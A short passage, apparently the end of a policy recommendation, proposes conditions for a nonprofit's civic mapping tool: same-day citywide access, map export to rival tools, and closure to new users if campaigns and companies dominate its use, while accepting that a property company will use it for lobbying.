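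If the mapper passes, the nonprofit should open it to the whole city on the same day and let residents export their maps to rival tools. It should also commit to closing the service to new users if campaigns and companies account for more than half of its use after a year. The property company will use the map to plan its lobbying, but this is tolerable because it could already pay consultants for a similar list of arguments, while the tenants could not.
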